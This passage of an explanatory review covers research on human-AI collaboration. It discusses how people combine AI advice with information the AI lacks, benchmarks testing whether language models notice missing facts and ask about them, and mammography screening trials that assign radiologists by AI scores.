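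Everyone in that experiment knew that the AI lacked the photograph, so it could not show whether telling people helps. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 664 people and house sales from Ames, Iowa. Participants saw eight facts about each house, but the AI lacked three: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. Without these facts, its accuracy was 70% instead of 81%. One group got no notice of the gap, another got a notice at the start, and a third got both that notice and a reminder for every house, with the missing facts highlighted. All participants practiced on 12 houses, learning the true price each time, and then estimated 12 more without feedback.

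Experienced house hunters had often ignored the AI, but with repeated reminders they relied more on a combination of its prediction and the facts it lacked. One of them described assuming that the AI's prediction was for an average house, then moving the price up or down for the bathrooms and materials. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends this kind of adjustment. A participant who got only the initial notice instead disregarded the AI because it was missing information.

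The reminders did not significantly improve accuracy. On average, people's estimates were closer to the true price than the AI's by $17,466 with no notice, $15,560 with the initial notice and $20,226 with repeated reminders. The initial notice alone made less experienced participants less accurate. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the notice made them aware of a gap without helping them adjust for it.

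The test may have been too easy for the reminders to show a benefit. People had only eight facts to consider and got feedback during practice, so even those who got no reminder learned to use the ratings and bathrooms. A doctor facing a long patient record might not learn which facts to use without a reminder. The reminders also gave equal prominence to the type of heating, which would have added less than one percentage point to the AI's accuracy, and this led less experienced people to try to use it during practice. A warning that mentions every missing input could similarly distract a doctor from the one that matters.

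### Doctors who had evidence the AI lacked

Doctors can get information that an AI lacks by watching what happens to their patients, but Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that they do not always learn from it. In an online experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients and saw the outcome after each decision. An AI had labeled half the patients highly sensitive to a drug and the other half less sensitive. The labels were wrong, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

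The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50. Their own choices had made the labels look more accurate, because at those treatment rates about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover. To discover the error, a doctor had to compare only the treated patients in the two groups. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to notice that too.

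Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays of real patients from Stanford's hospitals. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history, including the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had only the X-ray, and the radiologists knew this. The history can resolve ambiguities in the image. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung probably means pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

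For each patient, the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. Seeing the patient's history brought radiologists' assessments 4% closer to that average. Seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference to their accuracy on average, although the radiologists moved toward the predictions and the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The predictions improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The specialists had also seen the histories, which may have favored radiologists who saw them too.

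Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Giving it too little weight would only have made the advice less useful, but treating it as independent can move the radiologist's assessment in the wrong direction.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a shadow on the X-ray puts the chance at 70%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Since 30% is higher than 10%, a radiologist who treats the AI's figure as separate evidence becomes more confident. But 30% may be lower than expected for an X-ray with such a clear shadow, in which case it should make the radiologist less confident. The researchers estimate that a radiologist who treats the AI's figure as separate evidence would adjust their own estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5%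 of cases.

The radiologists followed the AI too little, while the hiring participants who saw its reasoning followed it too much. Naive advice weighting could produce both errors, since a fixed weight on the AI's advice is too low when the person has nothing to add and too high when the person knows something decisive. The radiologists also failed to allow for the evidence they shared with the AI, which changing the weight alone would not fix.

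### Assigning cases instead of sharing them

If people are bad at combining advice with their own knowledge, a hospital could stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which X-rays should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They set the cost of a human reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, almost every case should go to the AI alone. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined information perfectly, they should see it far more often.

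Because this arrangement sorts cases by the AI's prediction, no radiologist reads the patient's history when the AI is confident that an X-ray is clear, even if the history contradicts that prediction. The AI did better than radiologists on such cases on average, but it could still be wrong about a patient with an unusual history. The treating doctor could reduce this risk by flagging unusual histories before the software sorts the cases.

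The researchers calculated these results from the experiment and did not try the arrangement in a hospital. They also considered one condition at a time, and note that radiologists might behave differently if they knew the AI had already handled the easy cases.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) later tested such a system on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They first measured how often people correctly judged statements as true or false at each level of AI confidence. As in learning to defer, the AI should decide alone wherever it is right more often than people, but here the comparison is with people who have seen its assessment.

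The researchers then tested five arrangements in a new round, and accuracy in each was within 1.6 percentage points of their prediction. Automating the cases in which the AI was confident and leaving the rest to people worked best. Showing people the AI's assessment of the remaining cases made almost no difference. People who saw it gave it too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the value of their own information.

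The AI in that experiment was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best combination of people and AI would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. A better model can catch up with people on fact-checking because most of the evidence is public, but it would still lack the nurse's observation that the patient had turned gray unless someone recorded it.

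### Explaining what the AI did not see

These experiments suggest that an explanation may be more useful if it lists the information the AI had than if it justifies the recommendation. People can compare such a list with what they know, whereas a justification based on the available inputs can persuade them without helping them judge how much a missing fact matters. Holstein and colleagues report that some child-welfare staff overrode wrong scores using what callers had told them, but that staff were often unsure which facts the model had and wanted more help working this out.

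Software can list all its inputs, but it can list a missing fact only if its designers thought of it. On the ward, the screen might show "based on pulse, blood pressure and breathing; lactate pending". A nurse could then see that the score did not include skin color, even if the designers had never considered it. The screen could also prompt the nurse to say how much anything else they know should change the estimated risk.

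A hospital could also use past cases to find out where its staff have useful private information. If doctors' judgments predict outcomes among patients with the same score, the doctors know something the score lacks. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists working without AI gave higher probabilities to patients who had the condition than to patients who did not, even when the AI's predictions for both were about the same. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) presents a general method for measuring how much useful information people and AI each leave unused. The results could help designers decide which gaps to mention first.

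There is still little evidence for listing the AI's inputs. Only the demand-forecasting and Iowa house-price experiments compared people who got this information with people who did not. It reduced errors in the first and made no significant difference to accuracy in the second. Both experiments used ordinary volunteers and facts that the researchers had put on the screen. Neither compared a list of inputs with the AI's reasoning or tested whether a busy doctor would notice that an important fact was missing from the list. In the hiring experiment, everyone knew what the AI lacked, but seeing its reasoning still made them use the extra fact less well.

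## Tests of whether language models notice missing information and ask for it

In the hiring and house-price experiments, researchers told people what information the AI lacked. Someone who asks a language model for advice usually isn't told this, so the model has to notice what is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. A useful assistant would notice this, ask for the weight, and use the reply to calculate the dose.

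A model can notice that information is missing and still fail to ask for it, so researchers try to measure these steps separately. They usually take a problem with a known answer, remove a fact that the answer depends on, and see how the model responds. Because they chose what to remove, they can tell whether the model noticed the gap and whether it asked about the right thing. A hospital can seldom check this with its own records, because nobody knows everything that is missing from them.

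### Noticing that a question has no answer yet

Kirichenko and colleagues collected 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. They made some of these questions by deleting the background of a mathematics or science problem and keeping only the final question. Others rested on a false premise, asked for an opinion as if it were a fact, or had no known answer. They counted a reply as abstention if it expressed doubt or pointed out what was missing.

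The 20 models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is informative. Models were nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but they almost never abstained on a set of clinical questions that lacked details about the patient. It seems to be much easier for a model to recognize a well-known unsolved question than to notice that a detail such as the patient's allergies is missing. Size hardly helped, since a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as one with 8 billion.

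Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that the extra training had reduced abstention by 24% on average. The models often expressed doubt in the written steps but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models represented internally whether a problem was solvable but did not abstain when it wasn't. A user who sees only the final answer would therefore not be told about missing information that the model had partly detected.

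When Kirichenko and colleagues gave models a prompt describing situations in which they should not answer, the models declined to answer more often, without many more needless refusals. The researchers doubt that the prompt gives models a real ability to reason about uncertainty, but it costs a hospital or company almost nothing to try.

### Why models guess

Two models can answer the same number of questions correctly but give very different numbers of wrong answers. For example, each might answer 60 of 100 factual questions correctly. If one answers 60% of the other 40 wrongly and responds "I don't know" to the rest, it gives 24 wrong answers. If the other answers only 5% of them wrongly, it gives 2.

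A user who can't check the answers would be safer with the second model. It might still fail to notice that the dog's weight is missing, though, because that gap is in the question rather than in what the model has learned.

Ordinary scoring rewards guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model can correctly answer 70 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to those 30, it scores 70. If it guesses, it scores 76 on average, but 24 of its answers are wrong. Developers who choose the model with the highest score will therefore favor models that guess.

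A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If each wrong answer costs *k* points, a model with a chance *p* of being right gains on average by answering only when

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

With a penalty of 4 points for each wrong answer, a model should answer only when its answer is more than 80% likely to be correct. The model that guesses would then score 76 − 96 = −20, compared with the 70 it could get by abstaining on uncertain questions. Chow's rule for printed characters also applies here, with the test's designer setting the penalty.

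Training can create the same incentive if it rewards only right answers. Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The models abstained less often after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that such rewards make models worse at handling questions without an answer. For questions with missing background, abstention had already fallen sharply in the first stage, when the models learned from example answers, possibly because the examples included too few questions of this kind.

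### Choosing the question

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested whether a model that needs one more fact can tell which one. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and someone asks how many she has left. With *y* for the eggs left, *x*₀ for the eggs at the start and *x*₁ for the eggs eaten,

*y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, and *x*₁ = 1

The value of *y* can't be worked out from this, so the problem is underspecified. The only useful question is how many eggs Janet had at the start, since the number she ate is already known. Every other incomplete problem in the benchmark can likewise be solved with the answer to a single question. The model picks a question from a list, so the researchers can mark its choice right or wrong.

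The best models of 2024 and early 2025 chose correctly more than 90% of the time on school mathematics, but the best scores were 50% on logic puzzles and 47% on problems about moving stacked blocks. Those two scores were still much better than chance, since the average logic puzzle had about 38 choices and the average block problem had about 46. But a simple program that searched the possibilities step by step, up to ten steps deep, scored 99.8% on the logic puzzles and 93.9% on the block problems.

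When Li, Kim and Wang counted only the logic puzzles that a model could solve with the missing fact restored, its score for choosing the right question hardly changed, so being able to solve the complete problem was not enough to know what to ask. Noticing that information was missing was also only weakly related to identifying what was missing, with a rank correlation of 0.09 for the logic puzzles and at most 0.29 for any type of problem. In a mixture of complete and incomplete block problems, the correct answer was "not sure" for 42%, but three leading models gave that answer less than 5% of the time.

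A more recent test, *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026), compared a model's questions with random ones. It used 50 fictitious patients and showed the model 25%, 50%, 75% or all of each patient's record. The model could diagnose the patient, ask for more information or hand the case to a clinician. If it asked, it chose one question from a list about the rest of the record, got the answer, and then had to diagnose the patient or hand over the case.

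The Chinese model Qwen 3.8 chose a question in 105 cases. Yang and Wu then reran each case with a random question from the same list.

| After one answer | Question chosen by the model | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Model gave the right diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Diagnoses that were right | 64.8% | 66.7% |

Choosing its own questions may have made the model more willing to give a diagnosis, although statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the difference was real. It did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses. In the 81 cases where the model's question differed from the randomly chosen one, the model's choice led to a better outcome 16 times, a worse one 16 times and an equivalent one 49 times. Every question on the list concerned something in that patient's record, so a random choice was probably more useful here than it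 would be in a real consultation. Still, a doctor shouldn't assume that a model has the evidence it needs just because it asked a question first.

### Using the reply

Information can also reach a model without improving its answers. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned multiple-choice medical questions into conversations. One program played the doctor and started with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Another played the patient and answered questions from the full record. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5, one of the models tested, now several generations old.

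| What GPT-3.5 had to work with | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The full record | 55.8% |
| Age, sex and main complaint, with no questions | 45.6% |
| The same start, with the option of asking questions | 42.2% |
| The same conversations, without repeated questions and rewritten as a paragraph | 47.9% |
| The same start, with a separate check of confidence before each turn | 50.2% |

Letting the models ask questions lowered their accuracy by an average of 11.3%. In most cases they asked none. When GPT-3.5 did ask, its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points once the researchers removed the repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as a paragraph, which shows that the answers contained useful facts the model had failed to use well.

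The best system rated its confidence on a five-point scale three times before each decision to ask or answer, giving reasons each time. It closed about half of the gap between performance with the short description and performance with the full record. Giving reasons helped mainly by improving the questions, because the model wrote down what information was missing before deciding what to ask.

### Software requests that leave things out

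Programming is now a major use of language models, and software requests are often incomplete. *ClarEval* (2026) describes three ways to make a clear programming exercise incomplete: leaving out part of the goal, removing a constraint, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. For example, "list the ten latest orders, newest first" could become, respectively, "list the orders", "list the latest orders, newest first" or "list some recent orders". The second change is the most dangerous for a busy user, because software that showed five orders or fifty would still seem to work.

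People who try to write complete instructions also leave gaps. *TestJack* (2026) reports an audit of DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks whose instructions had been written from scratch and reviewed. In 29 of the tasks, the instructions left out at least one requirement that most of the otherwise successful models then skipped. In the two of these tasks that the auditors studied closely, every attempt they examined passed the official tests but failed an extra test based on the benchmark's own solution. Both tasks' instructions had two sensible readings, and the extra test accepted only one. If reviewed instructions have such gaps in about a quarter of tasks, ordinary users' requests probably have them more often.

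*SWE-Clar* (2026) tested nine leading models on real jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The models got incomplete requirements and could ask for clarification before building the software on their own. Asking improved the results, but they were still worse than with complete requirements. The researchers also asked each model questions about what the client wanted, and sometimes a model's answer about a requirement did not match the software it built. A client who checks a model's understanding by asking it to repeat the requirements could therefore still get the wrong product.

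### Instructions that fit more than one object

An instruction can also leave unclear which object it refers to. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person saw the finished pattern and an AI saw the 24 available pieces. The person might ask for "the pink spiral piece" when the AI could see two of them. They replayed recorded instructions with three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and asked each model to estimate how likely each piece was to be the right one.

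As instructions went from very detailed to vague, the models' errors rose from 0% to 77%, and their stated uncertainty rose from the equivalent of about 4 equally likely pieces to about 16. But when the researchers kept the wording the same and added similar pieces, errors rose from 19% to 50% while stated uncertainty barely changed. A model would often switch its top choice from the right pink spiral to the wrong one and remain almost as confident, rather than divide its probability between the two. Software that asks a question only when the model's stated uncertainty is high would miss many of these errors.

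The models seldom asked for clarification. When they saw the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 asked on 22.3% of the instructions that the AI in the original recordings had got wrong and on 11.1% of those it had got right. About 47% of the original placements were wrong, so in 100 instructions GPT-5 would ask roughly 10 useful questions and 6 unnecessary ones, and would not ask about 36 other instructions that had led to errors.

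Poelitz and colleagues then showed recordings to 210 people, who judged whether to accept the AI's moves. About 36% of the moves were right. In some versions the AI's message described the piece it had placed, and in others it also expressed doubt about some moves.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Right decisions in 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 42 |
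| Message describing the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56 |
| Description, with doubt expressed only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67 |
| Description, with doubt based on the model's stated uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54 |

Expressing doubt only on wrong moves worked well, but the researchers had to know which moves were wrong. When the doubt was based on the model's own figures, people did about as well as with the description alone. The description is more practical because the AI doesn't have to detect any uncertainty. If a doctor types "Can she go?" and the software replies "Yes, she can go home this afternoon", a doctor who was asking whether the patient could go to the scanner will see the mistake, which a bare "yes" would hide.

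### A trial with members of the public

In most of these tests, the missing facts were available from a complete record or a program playing the patient, but real people may not know which facts matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at the University of Oxford that examined how much difference this makes. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults up to two written scenarios each, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them to respond as if the scenario were happening to them. Participants chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

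Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. Participants either talked to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or used whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The models all date from 2024, so the scores are for an earlier generation.

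When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing an action than people who used other sources instead of a language model, and they were worse at naming conditions, with the other group's odds of naming a relevant one 1.76 times as high.

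The conversations show where the information was lost.

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Accuracy fell by an average of about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the final answer. So somewhat more than half of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

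Missing details explain much of the first loss, but probably not all of it. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16, the person began by giving only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the person later mentioned more symptoms, sometimes because the model asked. The models also made mistakes with the information they had. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but only one got the correct advice to seek emergency care. The other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

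The second loss occurred mostly because participants chose poorly among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than someone picking from the suggestions at random. A shorter list would also have been less likely to include a relevant condition, even if participants had understood the replies perfectly.

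Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. A model that interviewed users the same way could reduce the first loss. To reduce the second, it would also have to explain which possibility was most likely or most urgent, and why.

The trial also casts doubt on tests with simulated patients. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, a relevant condition appeared in 60.7% of final answers, far more than with real people. The simulated patients also did poorly on different scenarios than real people did. A model's score on a test like *MediQ* may therefore show how well it questions a cooperative program, but little about how it would do with a worried person who leaves out important details. The trial's participants used only models from 2024, so whether newer models do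 better with real users remains open.

### When a model asks too much

Answering a question takes people's time, which is worthwhile only if the answer could change the decision. When Li, Balachandran and colleagues fixed the number of questions in advance, instead of letting the model stop once it was confident, accuracy eventually fell as the number grew.

Some evidence suggests that coding agents ask more questions when they have more reason to. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that its agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often as tasks became more complex. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These figures don't show how many of the questions were necessary or how often the agent failed to notice missing information.

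Yang and Wu's experiment shows that a model may ask for more information even when there is none left to give. Qwen asked in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the record and in 50% when it had the whole record. With the whole record, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked in 6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Terra in 2%. The models did not know that the record was complete, so a request could be reasonable, but nobody could fulfill it.

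The researchers also ran Qwen on the same 200 cases with only two options, to diagnose or to abstain.

| | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The option to ask prevented 14 of the model's 32 wrong diagnoses, but the model made at least 12 new ones in other cases, so the total hardly changed. It also lost 43 correct diagnoses and gained only 16.

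The losses from the ward example give a rough idea of whether letting the model ask questions was worthwhile. Suppose a wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 100 units, a doctor's time on each undiagnosed case as 5, and answering a question as 0.5. Without the option to ask, the total loss is 3,200 + 315 = 3,515. With it, the model asks 130 questions, and the total is 3,000 + 460 + 65 = 3,525. Avoiding two wrong diagnoses saves 200 units, but the extra work for people adds 210, so the total loss rises slightly even if the doctors never make a mistake.

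Those figures would change if some diagnoses were much more dangerous to miss than others. The test also can't show which of the extra handovers were sensible, because its records include the right diagnosis for each patient but not the right moment to call a doctor. It does show that a model can ask many questions and still be wrong about as often as before.

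## Clinical studies that assign doctors to cases by the AI's output

Breast cancer screening has the largest studies in which how much human attention a case gets depends on an AI's output. Screening programs regularly invite women without symptoms for mammograms (breast X-rays). Only about 6 in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time on images that show none.

European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine every woman's images. In Germany, a radiographer takes two images of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the clinic *recalls* the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan. Most recalled women do not have cancer. Double reading takes a lot of time, and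 many countries are short of breast radiologists, so programs have a strong reason to use AI to reduce the reading. Programs that do this have to choose which women's images get less human attention.

### High risk and high uncertainty

Screening software usually gives each exam one score, and a higher score means cancer is more likely. A screening program can use the score to direct radiologists to the women at highest risk or to those for whom the right decision is least clear, who are often different women.

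Suppose that missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. If *p* is the chance of cancer, recall is the better choice when 20*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 5%. Consider three women with risks of 0.1%, 5% and 40%. A program that assigns doctors' attention by risk gives the most to the woman at 40%. A program that assigns it by uncertainty about whether to recall gives the most to the woman at 5%, because a small change in her estimated risk would change the decision. The woman at 40% may not have cancer, but her risk is far enough above 5% that recalling her is clearly the better choice.

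A score can also be low because the image gave the software too little information. If blur hides a tumor, the exam may look both low-risk and clear-cut. Neither way of using the score would then send the exam to an extra reader.

### Letting the AI settle the clearest cases

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used the AI's uncertainty to choose which exams a radiologist decides on, a method they called *decision referral*. The software gives each exam a score between 0 and 1. It classifies exams that score below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious. A radiologist decides on the rest without seeing the AI's assessment.

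The researchers tried this on past exams from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data. The exams included 2,793 with cancer and 80,058 without.

| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared | Exams the AI correctly settled as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
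| Decision referral, set to save the most reading | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, set to find the most cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone did worse than the average radiologist in both respects, but in the main setting the combination did better in both, because the AI outperformed radiologists on the exams at the two ends of its scale. The thresholds are also a policy choice, since a program can move them to save more work or to find more cancers, as the last two rows show.

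These results come from a simulation in which the AI's confident assessments were final. In practice, a radiologist might correct some of its mistakes and reject some of its correct assessments. Double reading had found all the cancers in the data, so the simulation could not show whether the AI would find cancers that both radiologists had missed. Vara, which developed the software, funded the study.

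### A "normal" tag and a safety net

The PRAIM study tested a later version of Vara's software in routine mammography screening in Germany, with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists still read every exam, though the AI could influence how they read it.

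1. The software scores each exam and tags the least suspicious ones, about 60%, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist.
2. The radiologist reads the images. If an exam has no tag, the radiologist sees no other assessment from the AI at this stage.
3. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious in an exam that the software ranks among the most suspicious 1.5%, an alert called the *safety net* appears. It marks the suspicious area and asks the radiologist to reconsider.
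4. The radiologist accepts or rejects the suggestion, and the consensus conference works as usual.

Like decision referral, this design uses the AI's confidence, since the software gives an assessment only at the two ends of its scale. After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it.

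The safety net accounted for many of the additional cancers. Its alert appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group, and radiologists changed their assessment for 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers found in the group. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only longer follow-up can show how often they were right.

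Radiologists found few cancers in the exams tagged "normal". They recalled 1,905 of these 154,891 women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 7,700 women tagged. In the control group, they found one for every 4,300 women whose exams the software also rated normal. The rate may be lower in the AI group because the tag made radiologists less careful, but the figures are unadjusted and based on only 45 cancers. Radiologists also recalled slightly more of the normal-rated women in the AI group (12.3 per 1,000, against 10.8), which does not suggest that they had stopped checking these exams.

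The radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged "normal", 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert, and 99 seconds on those with a safety-net alert. The researchers could measure times only in the AI group, so they could not tell how much of the difference was due to the tag. Images with nothing suspicious on them may take less time to read even without a tag.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams the AI rated normal (56.7% of the total). The AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers found and 15.0% fewer recalls than the control group. By the expected-loss reasoning from the theory section, two human readings of each normal-rated exam are hard to justify. But the calculation used past results, and radiologists might read the remaining exams differently if they no longer saw the easy ones.

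### Radiologists who switched software after seeing the tag

PRAIM was an observational study in which radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI software or their usual program. An exam joined the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report with the AI software. The AI's "normal" tag was already visible in the worklist, and some radiologists read the tagged exams in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest. The researchers had not expected the choice to depend on the AI's output. These radiologists switched because their usual program could enlarge all four images at once, and because marks made in one program did not display properly in the other at the consensus conference.

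As a result, the software rated 59.4% of exams in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The AI group therefore had a larger share of women who were very unlikely to have cancer, which made the AI seem worse at finding cancers than it was. The radiologist pairs who used the AI most may also have differed from the others in how readily they recalled women.

The researchers changed their analysis plan to correct for this. For each exam, they estimated how likely it was to be in the AI group, given the pair of radiologists and whether the software rated it normal. They then gave the most weight to exams that were equally likely to be in either group.

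| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in cancers found and turned a 16% increase in recalls into a slight decrease. The conclusion that the AI finds more cancers without more recalls therefore depends heavily on the statistical method. Eisemann and colleagues give good reasons to trust the method. The result hardly changed when they also adjusted for age, breast density and whether the woman had attended before. When they applied the method to a placebo instead of the AI, it found almost no effect (0.8%). Still, the method could not fully account for radiologists who switched programs after noticing something on an image.

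### One reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), avoided this problem by assigning women at random. After 105,934 women had mammograms, a computer assigned each of them to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The radiologists knew which group they were reading, but they rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so they could not choose exams by score.

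MASAI used risk. The software, called Transpara, gave each exam a score from 1 to 10.

1. One radiologist read exams that scored from 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10.
2. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the images themselves.
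3. The software flagged roughly the top 1% of exams as extra-high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The women most likely to have cancer therefore got a second reader, even when their images left little doubt about recalling them. This makes sense if the second reader's main job is to catch cancers that the first one missed, because cancer is more common among women with high scores. A woman whose score fell just below the cutoff got one reader, however uncertain the software's assessment was.

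| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the trial found 29% more cancers with 44.2% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. However, the AI reduced the number of readers, showed them each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas, and the results cannot show how much each of these contributed. The trial also did not compare assigning readers by risk with assigning them by uncertainty.

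The researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They hoped that knowing cancer was rare among low-scoring exams would lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on them, and that knowing it was more common among high-scoring exams would help them miss fewer cancers. This resembles using automation bias on purpose. It could be harmful if a score were low because of a poor image, since the only radiologist reading the exam would already expect to find nothing.

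The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with the extra-high-risk flag, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. Hernström and colleagues credit these decisions with keeping false alarms low. Unlike the doctors in the heart-sound trial, most of these radiologists were very experienced. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years of screening practice, and they could all learn from the test results of the women they recalled.

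### Cancers that appeared between screenings

The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which appear between a normal screening result and the next screening. If single reading missed dangerous cancers, more interval cancers should appear. Finding more cancers at screening is not enough to show that one reader is safe, because some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm.

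In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 and 93.

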